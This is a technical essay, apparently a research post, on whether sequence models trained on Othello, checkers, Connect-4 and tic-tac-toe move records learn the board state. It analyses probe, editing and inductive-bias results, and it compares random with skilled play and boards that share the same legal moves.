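The common argument assumes that a random player chooses each legal move with equal probability. *Emergent World Representations* describes a slightly different procedure, "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". The leaves of a game tree are its finished games. Taken literally, this means that every complete game was equally likely, and a move's probability would then depend on how many complete games follow it:

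$$P(m \mid h) = \frac{N(hm)}{N(h)},$$

where $N(h)$ is the number of complete games that begin with the history $h$.

Suppose Othello ended after three moves. If Black opens at C5, White's reply at C6 leaves Black four legal moves, while C4 and E6 leave five each. Sampling uniformly from the 14 complete games would give C6 a probability of 4/14, or about 0.29, and the other two replies about 0.36 each. Sampling moves uniformly gives each reply 1/3. In the full game, the number of games that follow each reply depends on every legal continuation to the end.

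The distinction affects how much of the board a next-move predictor needs. If the player samples moves uniformly, two boards with the same legal moves have the same next-move probabilities, so the next-move partition is enough. If the player samples complete games uniformly, those boards will usually have different probabilities, because different numbers of games follow from them. Predicting even one move exactly then depends on far more than which moves are legal. For predicting the whole future, the predictive states are the continuation classes under either sampling method, because $N(h)$ depends only on which continuations are legal and every legal move still has a positive probability.

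The evidence suggests that each move was chosen uniformly from the legal ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the weights of the same random-play network and state that the moves in its training data "are uniformly chosen". Cao and colleagues also describe the data as uniform-random legal play. *Emergent World Representations*, which Wattenberg co-authored, describes the games as "legal but otherwise random moves". In an appendix, it measures how far the network's predictions are from a uniform distribution over legal moves, which would be an odd comparison if complete games had been sampled with equal probability. Uniform moves are also much easier to generate. Choosing a legal move at random takes one line of code, whereas sampling complete games with exactly equal probability would ordinarily require the counts $N$, and Othello has far too many games to count.

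The README of likenneth's *Othello World*, the paper's code repository, offers the finished games as a download but doesn't explain how the moves were drawn. The ambiguous wording has spread to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which also describes its Othello games as a uniform sample from the game tree. "Leaves" was most likely a loose description of ordinary random play, which fits the rest of the evidence.

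### The same networks on longer tests

Vafa and colleagues ran their compression and distinction metrics on the two trained networks, with 1,000 samples for each test.

| Metric | Championship games | Random games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

They conclude that only the random-play network recovers the true rules of Othello. They also write that the older tests show the two networks "performing similarly", but this is hard to reconcile with the original results. The championship network's top move was illegal about 500 times as often as the random-play network's, and its probe made more than five times as many errors.

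The compression test is very strict, so a score of zero need not mean that a network completely fails to recognise when two routes lead to the same board. Random games rarely share a board after the opening, so a continuation can run for 50 moves or more. The 30 continuations then contain about 1,500 moves, and one disagreement is enough to fail. If the checks were independent, a network whose predictions agreed on 99.9 per cent of them would pass only about 22 per cent of pairs, and one with 99 per cent agreement would almost never pass. The zero shows that the order of the opening moves affects the championship network's predictions, but not how much.

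The acceptance threshold of 1 per cent also makes the test harder for the championship network. With ten legal moves, a good predictor of random play gives each one about 10 per cent, which would have to fall tenfold before the move counted as rejected. Championship players choose many legal moves only about 1 per cent of the time, so a small error in the predicted probability can push it across the threshold. Two networks with equally noisy representations of the board could therefore get very different scores. The championship records also pool many players, so even an ideal predictor might use the order of the opening moves.

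The distinction scores have a similar problem, which affects precision as well as recall. Suppose a move is legal on two boards, but experts often play it on the first and hardly ever on the second. A perfect predictor of expert play would accept the move on the first board and reject it on the second. This counts as an error because the move is legal on both boards. Part of the gap between 0.65 and 0.99 could therefore come from correct predictions of expert play.

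Detours are easier to interpret because every move is either legal or illegal. The table below gives Vafa and colleagues' results for random detours, and its third column adds a rough expectation for the championship network. The expectation assumes that a game lasts 60 moves, that the network chooses every move the experimenters don't replace, and that each choice independently has a 5.17 per cent chance of being illegal, its rate on ordinary championship games.

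| Moves replaced | Championship network, legal games | Expected from its usual error rate | Random-play network, legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

With no detours, the championship network does much better than its usual error rate suggests. A network that always takes its top move stays on the lines it has learned best, and from a fixed starting position it would play the same game every time. A single detour is often enough to lead it into an illegal move. When the experimenters replace 1 per cent of moves, about 55 per cent of games have no detour, since $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. If all of those stay legal, about three-quarters of the others must include an illegal move.

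With 10 per cent of moves replaced, the championship network scores 0.05 and the random-play network 0.97. The championship network's score is about what its ordinary error rate predicts, and the gap is so large mainly because small errors accumulate over a whole game. At 50 per cent, however, the championship network does worse than that error rate predicts. It chooses only about 30 moves per game and should finish a fifth of its games legally, but it finishes about one in a hundred. That implies an error rate of roughly 14 per cent per move, nearly three times the usual figure, although an estimate based on so few legal games is imprecise. These games contain positions that no expert would reach, so poor coverage in the training data is a likely cause. The results were much the same when the experimenters instead substituted the legal move that the network ranked lowest. With 10 per cent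 of moves replaced this way, 1 per cent of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 99 per cent for the random-play network.

The simplest test, whether the network's top-ranked move is legal, may therefore be the most informative about the championship network. A perfect predictor of expert play would never rank an illegal move first, however it ranked the legal ones. The championship network did so 5.17 per cent of the time on held-out championship games, where the style of play was familiar, so these errors show a failure to learn the rules, the board or both.

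### A 178-fold difference in data

The failure could come from the kind of game or from the number of games, as commenters on online forums pointed out early on. The random-play network trained on 20 million games and the championship network on about 112,000, a ratio of 178 to 1. This difference matters more because the networks are large. According to Cao and colleagues, the random-play network has 25.3 million weights. The championship training set contains at most 6.7 million moves, so a network of that size has nearly four weights for every move. The random training set has up to 1.2 billion moves, or about 47 for every weight. A network with so few examples can lower its training loss by memorising them, and Cao and colleagues suspect that the championship network relies on the statistics of familiar sequences.

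Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also suspected that the small dataset explained the poor results, and so trained on 16 million human chess games. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, dataset size mattered even among networks trained only on random games.

Some people in the forum discussion suggested that championship games teach the wrong rules, because experts hardly ever make some legal moves. That would explain why a network avoids unusual legal moves, but it doesn't easily explain why one prefers illegal moves, since a rule learned too narrowly from good play should rule out legal moves, not allow illegal ones. Another suggestion was that a network of this size can't learn both the rules and expert strategy. A third was that the network has learned the rules but applies them to the wrong board, because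 it has to reconstruct the position from the moves. This fits the probe results, in which about six squares per board are wrong. Changing the colour of one disc can make a move illegal, as D4 did for F4.

Training a network on 112,000 random games would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't do this. If its top move were illegal about 5 per cent of the time, dataset size would be enough to explain the championship result. If the figure were close to 0.01 per cent, the kind of game would have to matter. It isn't obvious which to expect. Random games reveal all the legal moves in a position after fewer visits to it, which should help. But championship games often repeat popular openings, and a network that has learned an expert's usual reply can choose a legal move without knowing the others. Training the championship network on 20 million expert games would be an even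 better test, but the two websites had only 140,526 between them.

Training on 20 million random games produced a much more accurate representation of the board than training on 112,000 championship games, but the cause could be either the number of games or the type of play. The Othello figures therefore can't support the claim that predicting skilled play requires tracking less of the board.

### Which squares the championship network uses

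*Emergent World Representations* also contains evidence pointing the other way, from a test of which squares influence each network's choice of move. For each of the 64 squares, the test uses gradient descent to change the network's activations until the nonlinear probe reports a different state for that square. It makes the change at the most recent move, starting at one of the middle layers and repeating it at each later layer, because the later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. The network then finishes its prediction, and the test measures how much the probability of the original top move has fallen. The results form a *latent saliency map*, a picture of the board in which the most influential squares stand out.

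Before drawing the maps, the researchers tested whether such edits have sensible effects. They used 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as mistakes both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, compared with about 2.6 if the edits had had no effect. Its predictions therefore follow the edited board, even when legal play could never produce that board. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the information the probe reads affects the network's choice of move.

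In the maps for the random-play network, the influential squares are almost exactly those that make the top move legal. In the maps for the championship network, these squares usually matter too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising, since expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few simple patterns are enough to predict skilled play. A move is legal in Othello if it traps at least one line of discs, so a few squares may be enough to confirm that a particular move is legal. Predicting that an expert will prefer that move to nine other legal ones can require many more squares. The maps suggest that the championship network learned to use some of that extra information, even though its representation of the board was less accurate. A small dataset can leave a network worse at tracking the board even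 when skilled play makes more of the board relevant, so a high probe error doesn't show that the task needed little of the board.

The maps are suggestive but not conclusive. They show a handful of positions and explain only the top move in each, so they don't measure how many squares either network uses on average. The probe is also less accurate on the championship network, which makes it harder to know whether an edit changed only the intended square. An edit can disturb other squares, and an extra penalty meant to prevent this brought no clear improvement. The accuracy test is also inconclusive for expert play, because it compares predictions with all legal moves, and a network can predict expert moves well without ranking every legal move highly.

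The method can also miss squares that matter. If a move traps discs along two lines, changing one line leaves the move legal, so the method may miss both. If a move traps several discs in a row, the method tends to show only the first. These omissions could make the random-play network seem to depend on less of the board than it does. They don't easily explain why the championship maps include so many squares that are irrelevant to legality.

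### Checkers with the result reversed

A study of checkers found almost the opposite pattern in legal moves. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks, one character at a time, on 22,607 human games and on 16 million games of uniformly random moves, then had them generate games. By the end of training, all 100 games from the eight-layer network trained on human play were legal, with 4,808 legal moves in total. The network trained on random play produced only around a hundred legal moves, despite having about 700 times as many training games. Yet linear probes recovered the board about equally well from both. The best accuracies were 86.6 per cent for human play and 87.2 per cent for random play, compared with 75.7 per cent for random weights.

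The legality result is weak evidence that human games teach the rules better. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each, so the human-play network could have been trained on every game more than 2,600 times and may have reproduced memorised games. Joshi and colleagues also found training on random games less stable, and the random-play network's hundred or so legal moves are fewer than the human-play network produced after its first 500 steps. A problem with training or generating the games is at least as likely an explanation as the style of play. The probe result is harder to dismiss, since it shows that a probe can read the board state from a network that produces almost no legal moves.

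## Different boards with the same legal moves

A perfect predictor of random play needs only the parts of the board that affect which moves are legal, now or later. In Othello, it can ignore much of the board. Some pairs of boards have the same legal moves now but different ones later, while other pairs never differ in their legal moves.

### Boards that differ later and boards that never do

Suppose Black opens at C5 in one game and at D6 in another. Either move turns the white disc on D5 black, so the two boards differ only in the position of Black's new disc. White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6 in both games. The table lists the moves Black can make after each reply.

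| White's reply | Black's legal moves if Black opened at C5 | Black's legal moves if Black opened at D6 |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| E6 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 |
| C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |

The next-move partition puts the two boards in the same group. Their legal moves still match after White plays C4 or E6, but differ after C6. Black can then play C7 in the first game, because the white disc on C6 lies between C7 and the black disc on C5. In the second game C5 is empty, so C7 traps nothing. The boards therefore belong to different continuation classes, and anyone predicting the whole game has to distinguish them.

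Late in the game, many differences between boards can no longer affect which moves are legal. Suppose only the corner A1 is still empty. Whether a player can move there depends on the 21 discs in the row, column and diagonal that start at A1. The colours of the other 42 discs have no effect on any legal continuation. Two boards with the same colours on those 21 squares and the same player to move are therefore in the same continuation class, even if a different player is winning on each.

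Finished boards are the extreme case, because none of them has any legal moves. If every disc in Othello turned white the moment the game ended, the move records would be the same as those of the ordinary game. Records of random games therefore can't show the colours on a finished board, or who won. A network could still work out those colours by applying the flipping rule it learned from earlier moves, but nothing in the records shows that the rule still holds at the end.

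### Mine and theirs

Legal moves are not enough to tell black from white at any stage of the game. If every disc in a position changes colour and the other player is given the turn, the mover's discs and the opponent's discs are still on the same squares. Legality depends only on where those two sets of discs are, so the same moves are legal. Each move also turns over discs on the same squares, so the resulting positions are again colour-swapped copies of each other. The same argument applies to every later turn, including missed turns, so the two original positions have the same legal continuations.

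Othello would therefore produce the same records if the starting colours were swapped and White moved first. The records are at most enough to infer whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and in the example with one empty corner they aren't enough even for that.

This fits the encoding that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in Li and colleagues' random-play network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, linear probes that classify squares as black, white or empty reach at most 75.0 per cent accuracy. When the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best linear probe reaches 99.6 per cent, or about one wrong square in every four boards. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each turn gives 61.8 per cent.

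They also added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activations at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the network averaged 0.10 errors in its list of legal moves for the edited board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that take information from earlier moves, use only the mover's own past moves or only the opponent's.

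*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the probes on the same network and got similar linear accuracies, 74.5 per cent for absolute colours and 98.6 per cent for relative ones. It attributes the lower figure entirely to knowing where discs have been placed. Nonlinear probes in the Nanda paper still recover the absolute colours with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy, because a probe can work out a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it is. The colour-swap argument explains why the network doesn't need to store colours in an absolute form, but it doesn't imply that they can't be reconstructed.

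A relative encoding is vulnerable to missed turns, which the history doesn't record. After a missed turn, a network that assumes the players always alternate would get the owner of every disc wrong. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the network's top move is legal in 99.94 per cent of positions overall but in 98.67 per cent of positions after a missed turn, an error rate about 20 times higher.

### Small errors now, large differences later

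Correct next-move probabilities after *every* history determine the probability of every complete game. A perfect predictor of random play gives the same output after C5 as after D6, but it must give different outputs after C5 C6 and D6 C6.

The guarantee does not hold for a predictor that is only nearly correct. Suppose a predictor cannot tell whether Black opened at C5 or D6. It can still predict White's reply without any loss. If White plays C6, the best it can do is to give E3 and F4, which are legal on both boards, a probability of 1/4 each, and the four moves that are legal on only one board 1/8 each. Black plays one of those four moves half the time, and the predictor gave it half the correct probability, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. But only half of random games begin with C5 or D6, and White replies at C6 in only a third of those. Averaged over 60 moves, the expected loss from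 this mistake at Black's second move is about 0.0014 bits per move.

Missing a difference between two boards hurts a model's predictions even less when the difference shows up further ahead. Random play can in principle reveal every difference in legal moves, but some appear very rarely. If two boards differ only after one particular sequence of five moves, and there are ten legal moves at each step, random players will follow that sequence on average once in 100,000 visits. Training on random games then provides almost no pressure to distinguish the boards. Skilled players might choose that sequence most of the time, and their games would then provide much more.

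### Testing what a network learns from a few examples

The next question is whether trained networks actually merge boards that have the same legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues approach it by teaching networks new tasks. Their *inductive bias probe* measures how a network generalises from a small number of examples:

1. Assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random. Histories that lead to the same state get the same label.
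2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories, which means training it a little further to output the labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Because the labels are random, no single copy can be right or wrong about states missing from its 100 examples. The scores therefore depend on which histories get the same prediction across all the copies. If a network generalises by state, two histories that reach the same state should always get the same prediction, and two that reach different states should get the same prediction no more often than chance. R-IB measures the first property, *respecting* state, and D-IB measures the second, *distinguishing* states. Both scores are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one.

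Their two test worlds are random Othello and the five-position random walk described earlier, with every walk now starting at the left-hand wall. For Othello they used 210 ten-move openings, all containing the same moves in different orders. Had they used ordinary random games, a network that only recognised reorderings would have looked as if it tracked the board, because two histories in such games rarely reach the same board unless one is a reordering of the other.

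The tests covered transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (the RNN and the LSTM) and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also carries a state forward. Each network's top move was legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time on Othello and always legal on the walk.

| Network | Walk: respects state | Walk: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
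| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The transformer has the lowest scores on the walk. It is the only one of these designs that can count earlier moves again instead of carrying the position forward. Networks trained on shorter rows, with as few as two positions, scored higher.

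A transformer with random weights, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.708 on Othello for respecting state and 0.843 for distinguishing states. Training to predict legal moves on 20 million random games barely changed the first score but lowered the second to 0.624, meaning the trained transformer treated different boards alike more often.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal moves. They first fine-tuned the move-prediction networks to output the whole board. The outputs often contained errors, especially from the Mamba networks, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. They write that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves.

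Some of these matches would occur by chance, because many discs don't affect the current legal moves and a randomly placed error will sometimes leave those moves unchanged. The result would be more informative alongside the match rate for random errors of the same size.

The second, more systematic test divides pairs of different states into those with the same set of legal moves and those with different sets, and calculates a separate score for how well the network distinguishes the states in each group. A network that generalised only according to which next moves are legal would score 0 on the first group and 1 on the second.

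| Network | Walk: same legal set | Walk: different legal sets | Othello: same legal set | Othello: different legal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

In all ten comparisons, the score is lower when the sets of legal moves match. Vafa and colleagues report that every gap is statistically significant, but some are small relative to the uncertainties in the scores. For the transformer on the walk, the gap is 0.084 and each score has an uncertainty of 0.037, so the gap can be significant only if the two scores vary together.

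The scores for pairs with the same legal set are also far from zero. All the networks still distinguish these states to a considerable extent, so the evidence suggests only a tendency to merge them.

Even the tendency may arise just because the networks treat similar states alike. On the walk, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal set and are also close together. Two different positions from that group are 1.33 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal sets are 2.29 steps apart. A network that confused neighbouring positions, regardless of their legal moves, would produce the same kind of gap. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common too. Split scores for untrained networks would show how much of the gap was there before training, but Vafa and colleagues don't give them. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares would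 be another useful check.

### Fine-tuning behaviour and stored information

A more basic objection is that these tests measure how a network generalises after fine-tuning, which isn't the same as what its activations contain. A network could represent the full board in its middle layers and the legal moves in its last layers. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning might use whatever information is closest to the output. Boards with the same legal moves would then appear to merge, even though the network had distinguished them a few layers earlier.

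The results depend on how much fine-tuning the network gets. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scores 0.363 for distinguishing states. With 500, it scores 0.853, but its score for respecting state falls from 0.862 to 0.578. The original network was the same each time, so these scores can't directly measure what it had stored.

Vafa and colleagues' own transfer tests also suggest that a transformer trained on random games retains more than the set of legal moves. One task was to say whether there are more black or white discs on the board, which can depend on every disc, including those with no effect on legal moves. The transformer trained on random games reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights.

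The linear probe's 99.6 per cent accuracy is the best evidence that the random-play network stores more than the set of legal moves, since that average includes all the discs that don't matter for the next move. Vafa and colleagues argue that probes can't show which of the information stored in a network it uses. They also point out that probe results change with the choice of labels, as the difference between "black" and "mine" shows, while their own test depends only on whether two states are the same. Both points are fair, but they concern how the network uses the board. The editing experiments answer part of the first point.

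The two sets of results are compatible if networks store the unneeded squares less reliably than the needed ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn found this pattern in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026). They trained a transformer on random Othello games and compared linear probes on squares that affect the current legal moves with probes on squares that don't. Accuracy was higher for the useful squares at every layer, and the gap widened in later layers, but accuracy on the other squares was still better than chance.

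They also traced why by splitting the gradient of the loss, which training uses to adjust a network's weights, into three parts for each activation. The direct part comes from predicting the next move. The second part, *pre-caching*, comes from later predictions that use attention to read the activation, so it trains the network to compute information before it is needed. The third, *circuit sharing*, arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every point in the game. Weights that learn to compute the owner of F4 in positions where it matters will tend to compute it in other positions too.

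To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues trained the network twice with the same random seed and order of games. In the second run, they calculated how far each part of each update moved the network towards its final representation of a square. For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. Pre-caching contributed between 0.6 and 3.1, and circuit sharing between 2.9 and 9.9. So a network seems to keep track of these squares mainly because they affect the next move at other times.

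### A bag of heuristics

A network might represent the board accurately without using anything like the rules of Othello. A 2024 research post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the random-play network calculates the board and the legal moves. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't check who holds B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct it.

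The neurons involved in choosing moves are just as local. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as one opposing disc between the empty square and one of the mover's discs. The researchers found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect a group of patterns that make one particular square legal. In three of the middle and later layers, such neurons cover 75.2 per cent of the patterns. Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowers the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corners are never legal at the start and often legal near the end.

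The post concludes that the network probably uses many independent rules of thumb, though it can't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. One commenter objected that rules of thumb and a compact algorithm may be hard to tell apart. A short program that checks each square for legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if a computer ran all the checks at once. A transformer has to work roughly this way, because it has eight layers to process up to 59 moves and can't start each move from the finished board it computed for the previous one. The rules of thumb are therefore good evidence about how the network tracks the board, but they don't show that it fails to track it.

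Different boards with the same legal moves may still explain some of the merging. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg recorded the first layer at which the probe got the whole board right and the first layer at which the network's most probable moves were exactly the legal ones. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probe got the board right. This remained true when the probe only had to get right the discs that make each legal move possible. Towards the end of the game, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a few simple rules may be enough to predict them.

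The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg say they can't tell whether the network uses the board less because it has easier rules, or uses the rules because the board is difficult to compute. The network still makes some use of the board in the second half of the game, since editing the stored board still works there, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

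### Does a network drop what it never needs?

A more direct test would change the rules so that part of the board did not affect which moves were legal. If a network trained on random play keeps only the information it needs, a probe should then fail on that part. None of the Othello variants that Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built in *MetaOthello* provides this test.

Chawla and colleagues' NoMidFlip variant of Othello keeps the usual rule for legal moves but turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Their Iago variant is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. DelFlank is the closest candidate for a game in which part of the board never affects the legal moves. In DelFlank, a move is legal if it is next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Who owns a disc with no empty neighbours doesn't affect the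 next set of legal moves, but it can determine which discs disappear later and therefore which squares become available, so no region of the board stays irrelevant for the whole game. The researchers found that linear probes could accurately read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every variant.

In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues trained one network on an equal, unlabelled mixture of ordinary Othello and DelFlank games. The same moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards. The network might need both boards for a short move history, but a long history that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, they expect about 19,500 to be also legal in ordinary Othello after five moves, 19 after ten, and no more than one beyond the twelfth. On histories legal in both games, a probe for the ordinary board was about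 99 per cent accurate at the fifth layer, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67 per cent accurate, although it was accurate on random DelFlank games.

The network's representation of the unneeded board had apparently decayed. Pushing its second-layer activations towards DelFlank raised the probe's accuracy to 77.4 per cent, so part of the DelFlank board was recoverable. When Chawla and colleagues mixed ordinary Othello with NoMidFlip, where long histories often remain ambiguous, the network kept information about both boards, and its two representations of a square differed most where the boards themselves were most likely to differ. These results suggest that networks do keep less state when they don't need it, but the DelFlank training data also contained almost no long games of this kind, so the network had little opportunity to learn their boards. The researchers also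 trained each network only once.

Making every empty square next to a disc legal, whatever the colours, would be a poor test because the records would be the same as for a game with plain grey discs. No network could learn from them that discs change colour. A better variant would follow the ordinary rules for 30 moves and then allow a move on any empty square. The network would need the colours only for the first half of the game. If circuit sharing is as strong as Rofin and colleagues' measurements suggest, a probe should still find the colours for some time after move 30.

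## Connect-4 and tic-tac-toe, where skilled play needs more of the board

In Othello, disc colours affect which moves are legal, so a predictor of random play has to track many of them. In Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free place in its column, and the first player to line up four discs wins. A move is legal whenever its column has room. If the players carry on after a win until all 42 places are full, the legal moves depend only on the heights of the seven columns, so a predictor of random play doesn't need to track disc colours.

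### Counting heights and colours

Each column holds between zero and six discs, so there are $7^7 = 823{,}543$ combinations of heights. Each combination is its own continuation class. For example, if column 3 holds two discs in one position and four in another, three more moves in column 3 are legal only in the first. The next-move partition depends only on which columns are full, so it has just $2^7 = 128$ groups.

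There are far more coloured positions, exactly 4,531,985,219,092 according to *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2011), which reports that John Tromp reached the same figure by a different method. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) confirms it. Older counts differ partly because they include impossible boards. For instance, MathWorld's *Connect Four* gives an older count of 56 arrangements after two moves, but seven of these are impossible because the second player's disc lies underneath the first player's, which leaves 49.

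The figure of 4.5 trillion assumes that play stops at a win. Edelkamp and Kissmann found more positions when play continues, so each combination of heights has at least 5.5 million coloured positions on average.

Tic-tac-toe gives a smaller version of the same contrast. If the players always fill the board, legality depends only on which of the nine squares are occupied, and there are $2^9 = 512$ possible sets. After $k$ moves, O holds half the occupied squares, rounded down, and X holds the rest. The number of coloured boards is therefore

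$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\binom{k}{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor} = 6{,}046.$$

| Game, played until the board is full | Groups by next legal moves | Continuation classes | Coloured boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 512 | 512 | 6,046 |
| Connect-4 | 128 | 823,543 | more than 4.5 trillion |

An exact predictor of random play needs only the continuation class. A skilled player trying to make the first line also needs to know the colours of the pieces. The tic-tac-toe games 1 5 2 9 and 1 2 5 9 fill the same squares, but X can win immediately on square 3 only in the first. In the second, X can create two threats by playing square 4 or 7, and O can block only one.

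### Two Connect-4 positions with the same heights

A Connect-4 history can be written as the list of columns played. The histories 2 5 3 3 4 4 and 5 2 3 3 4 4 both leave one disc in each of columns 2 and 5 and two discs in each of columns 3 and 4, with the first player to move.

| History | First player's discs | Second player's discs | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 3 3 4 4 | Bottom of 2, 3 and 4 | Bottom of 5, second row of 3 and 4 | 1 |
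| 5 2 3 3 4 4 | Bottom of 3, 4 and 5 | Bottom of 2, second row of 3 and 4 | 6 |

If play continues until the board is full, a predictor of random games never needs to distinguish these positions, but a predictor of skilled games does. Suppose the skilled player takes the winning column with probability 0.98 and splits the rest evenly among the other six. If the two histories are equally common, a predictor that uses only the column heights can do no better than give columns 1 and 6 about 49 per cent each, for an excess loss of 0.95 bits on this move.

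Remembering the last few moves doesn't help either, because the last four are identical. In the five-position walk, by contrast, the last move was nearly always enough to predict the skilled walker's next move.

Predicting many Connect-4 moves takes less information than this. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a simple player that wins immediately if it can, otherwise blocks an immediate win, and otherwise plays the most central legal column. It needs colours to find wins and blocks, but when there are none, the column heights determine its move. A disc's colour also stops mattering to any player who cares only about the result once every line of four through that disc contains both colours, because the disc can no longer help anyone win. Predicting skilled play therefore doesn't necessarily require distinguishing all 4.5 trillion positions, though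 it does require more than the column heights.

### When a line ends the game

Under the normal rules, a completed line ends the game, so even a predictor of random play needs the colours to tell whether the game is over.

In tic-tac-toe, a completed line ends about 65 per cent of random games before the board is full. Suppose a predictor tracks which squares are occupied but estimates the chance that the game has ended only from the number of moves played. Its loss over a whole game exceeds an exact predictor's by the entropy of the game's length, because the length is the only thing it predicts less accurately.

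| Moves in a random game | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.095 | 0.088 | 0.264 | 0.200 | 0.352 |

The entropy is 2.13 bits per game, or about 0.25 bits per prediction. Using the pattern of occupied squares lowers a predictor's excess slightly, for instance from 0.45 to 0.41 bits after five moves. Ignoring colours still raises the excess more than ignoring the walker's position did in the earlier example.

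In Connect-4, the end symbol matters less at first. No game can end before the seventh move, and a random game ends on that move with probability 0.016. The winning line can then only be four discs in a column or along the bottom row. A predictor that uses only this average probability has an excess loss of 0.12 bits at that point.

Completed lines become more common later in the game. In Böck's counts, positions with a line of four make up 1.3 per cent of distinct positions after seven moves, 16 per cent after 20 and 51 per cent after 42, when the remaining full boards are draws. These percentages give every position equal weight, so they aren't the probabilities that a random player has just completed a line. But the total loss from predicting when the game ends is still limited, because a game lasts between 7 and 42 moves and the entropy of 36 possible lengths is at most $\log_2 36 \approx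 5.17$ bits. A 20-move game requires 21 predictions, including the end symbol, so the average is no more than 0.25 bits per prediction.

The rule that four in a row ends the game is also hard to describe compactly. Edelkamp and Kissmann used binary decision diagrams, which store large sets of positions. They proved that if play continues after a win, the positions after any given number of moves fit into diagrams of manageable size. They also proved that a diagram for the end rule grows exponentially with the shorter side of the board. On the standard board, ignoring the end rule cut their computing time from 4 hours 48 minutes to 11 minutes, even though it increased the number of positions. These results concern one kind of data structure and don't show that the rule is equally difficult for a neural network.

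For exact prediction, the end symbol almost removes the difference between random and skilled play. A continuation class includes every way the game can continue and where each continuation ends. If the game ends before the board is full, the last player to move has won. A player who cares only about the result can therefore choose nearly every move using only the continuation class. The exception is when only one square or column is still open, because a final move that wins and one that draws can leave the same record. This is not rare in tic-tac-toe, where X wins on the ninth move in 22.5 per cent of random games.

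The difference in loss remains for the two Connect-4 histories under the normal end rule. A random player chooses column 1 or 6 only two times in seven. Either move ends one game but not the other, so a predictor that merged the positions loses one bit at the next prediction. This averages 0.29 bits, compared with the 0.95 bits it loses immediately when predicting the skilled player. Other random continuations may reveal the colours later, but skilled play reveals them sooner because the player acts on the threat.

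### A board with a thousand rows

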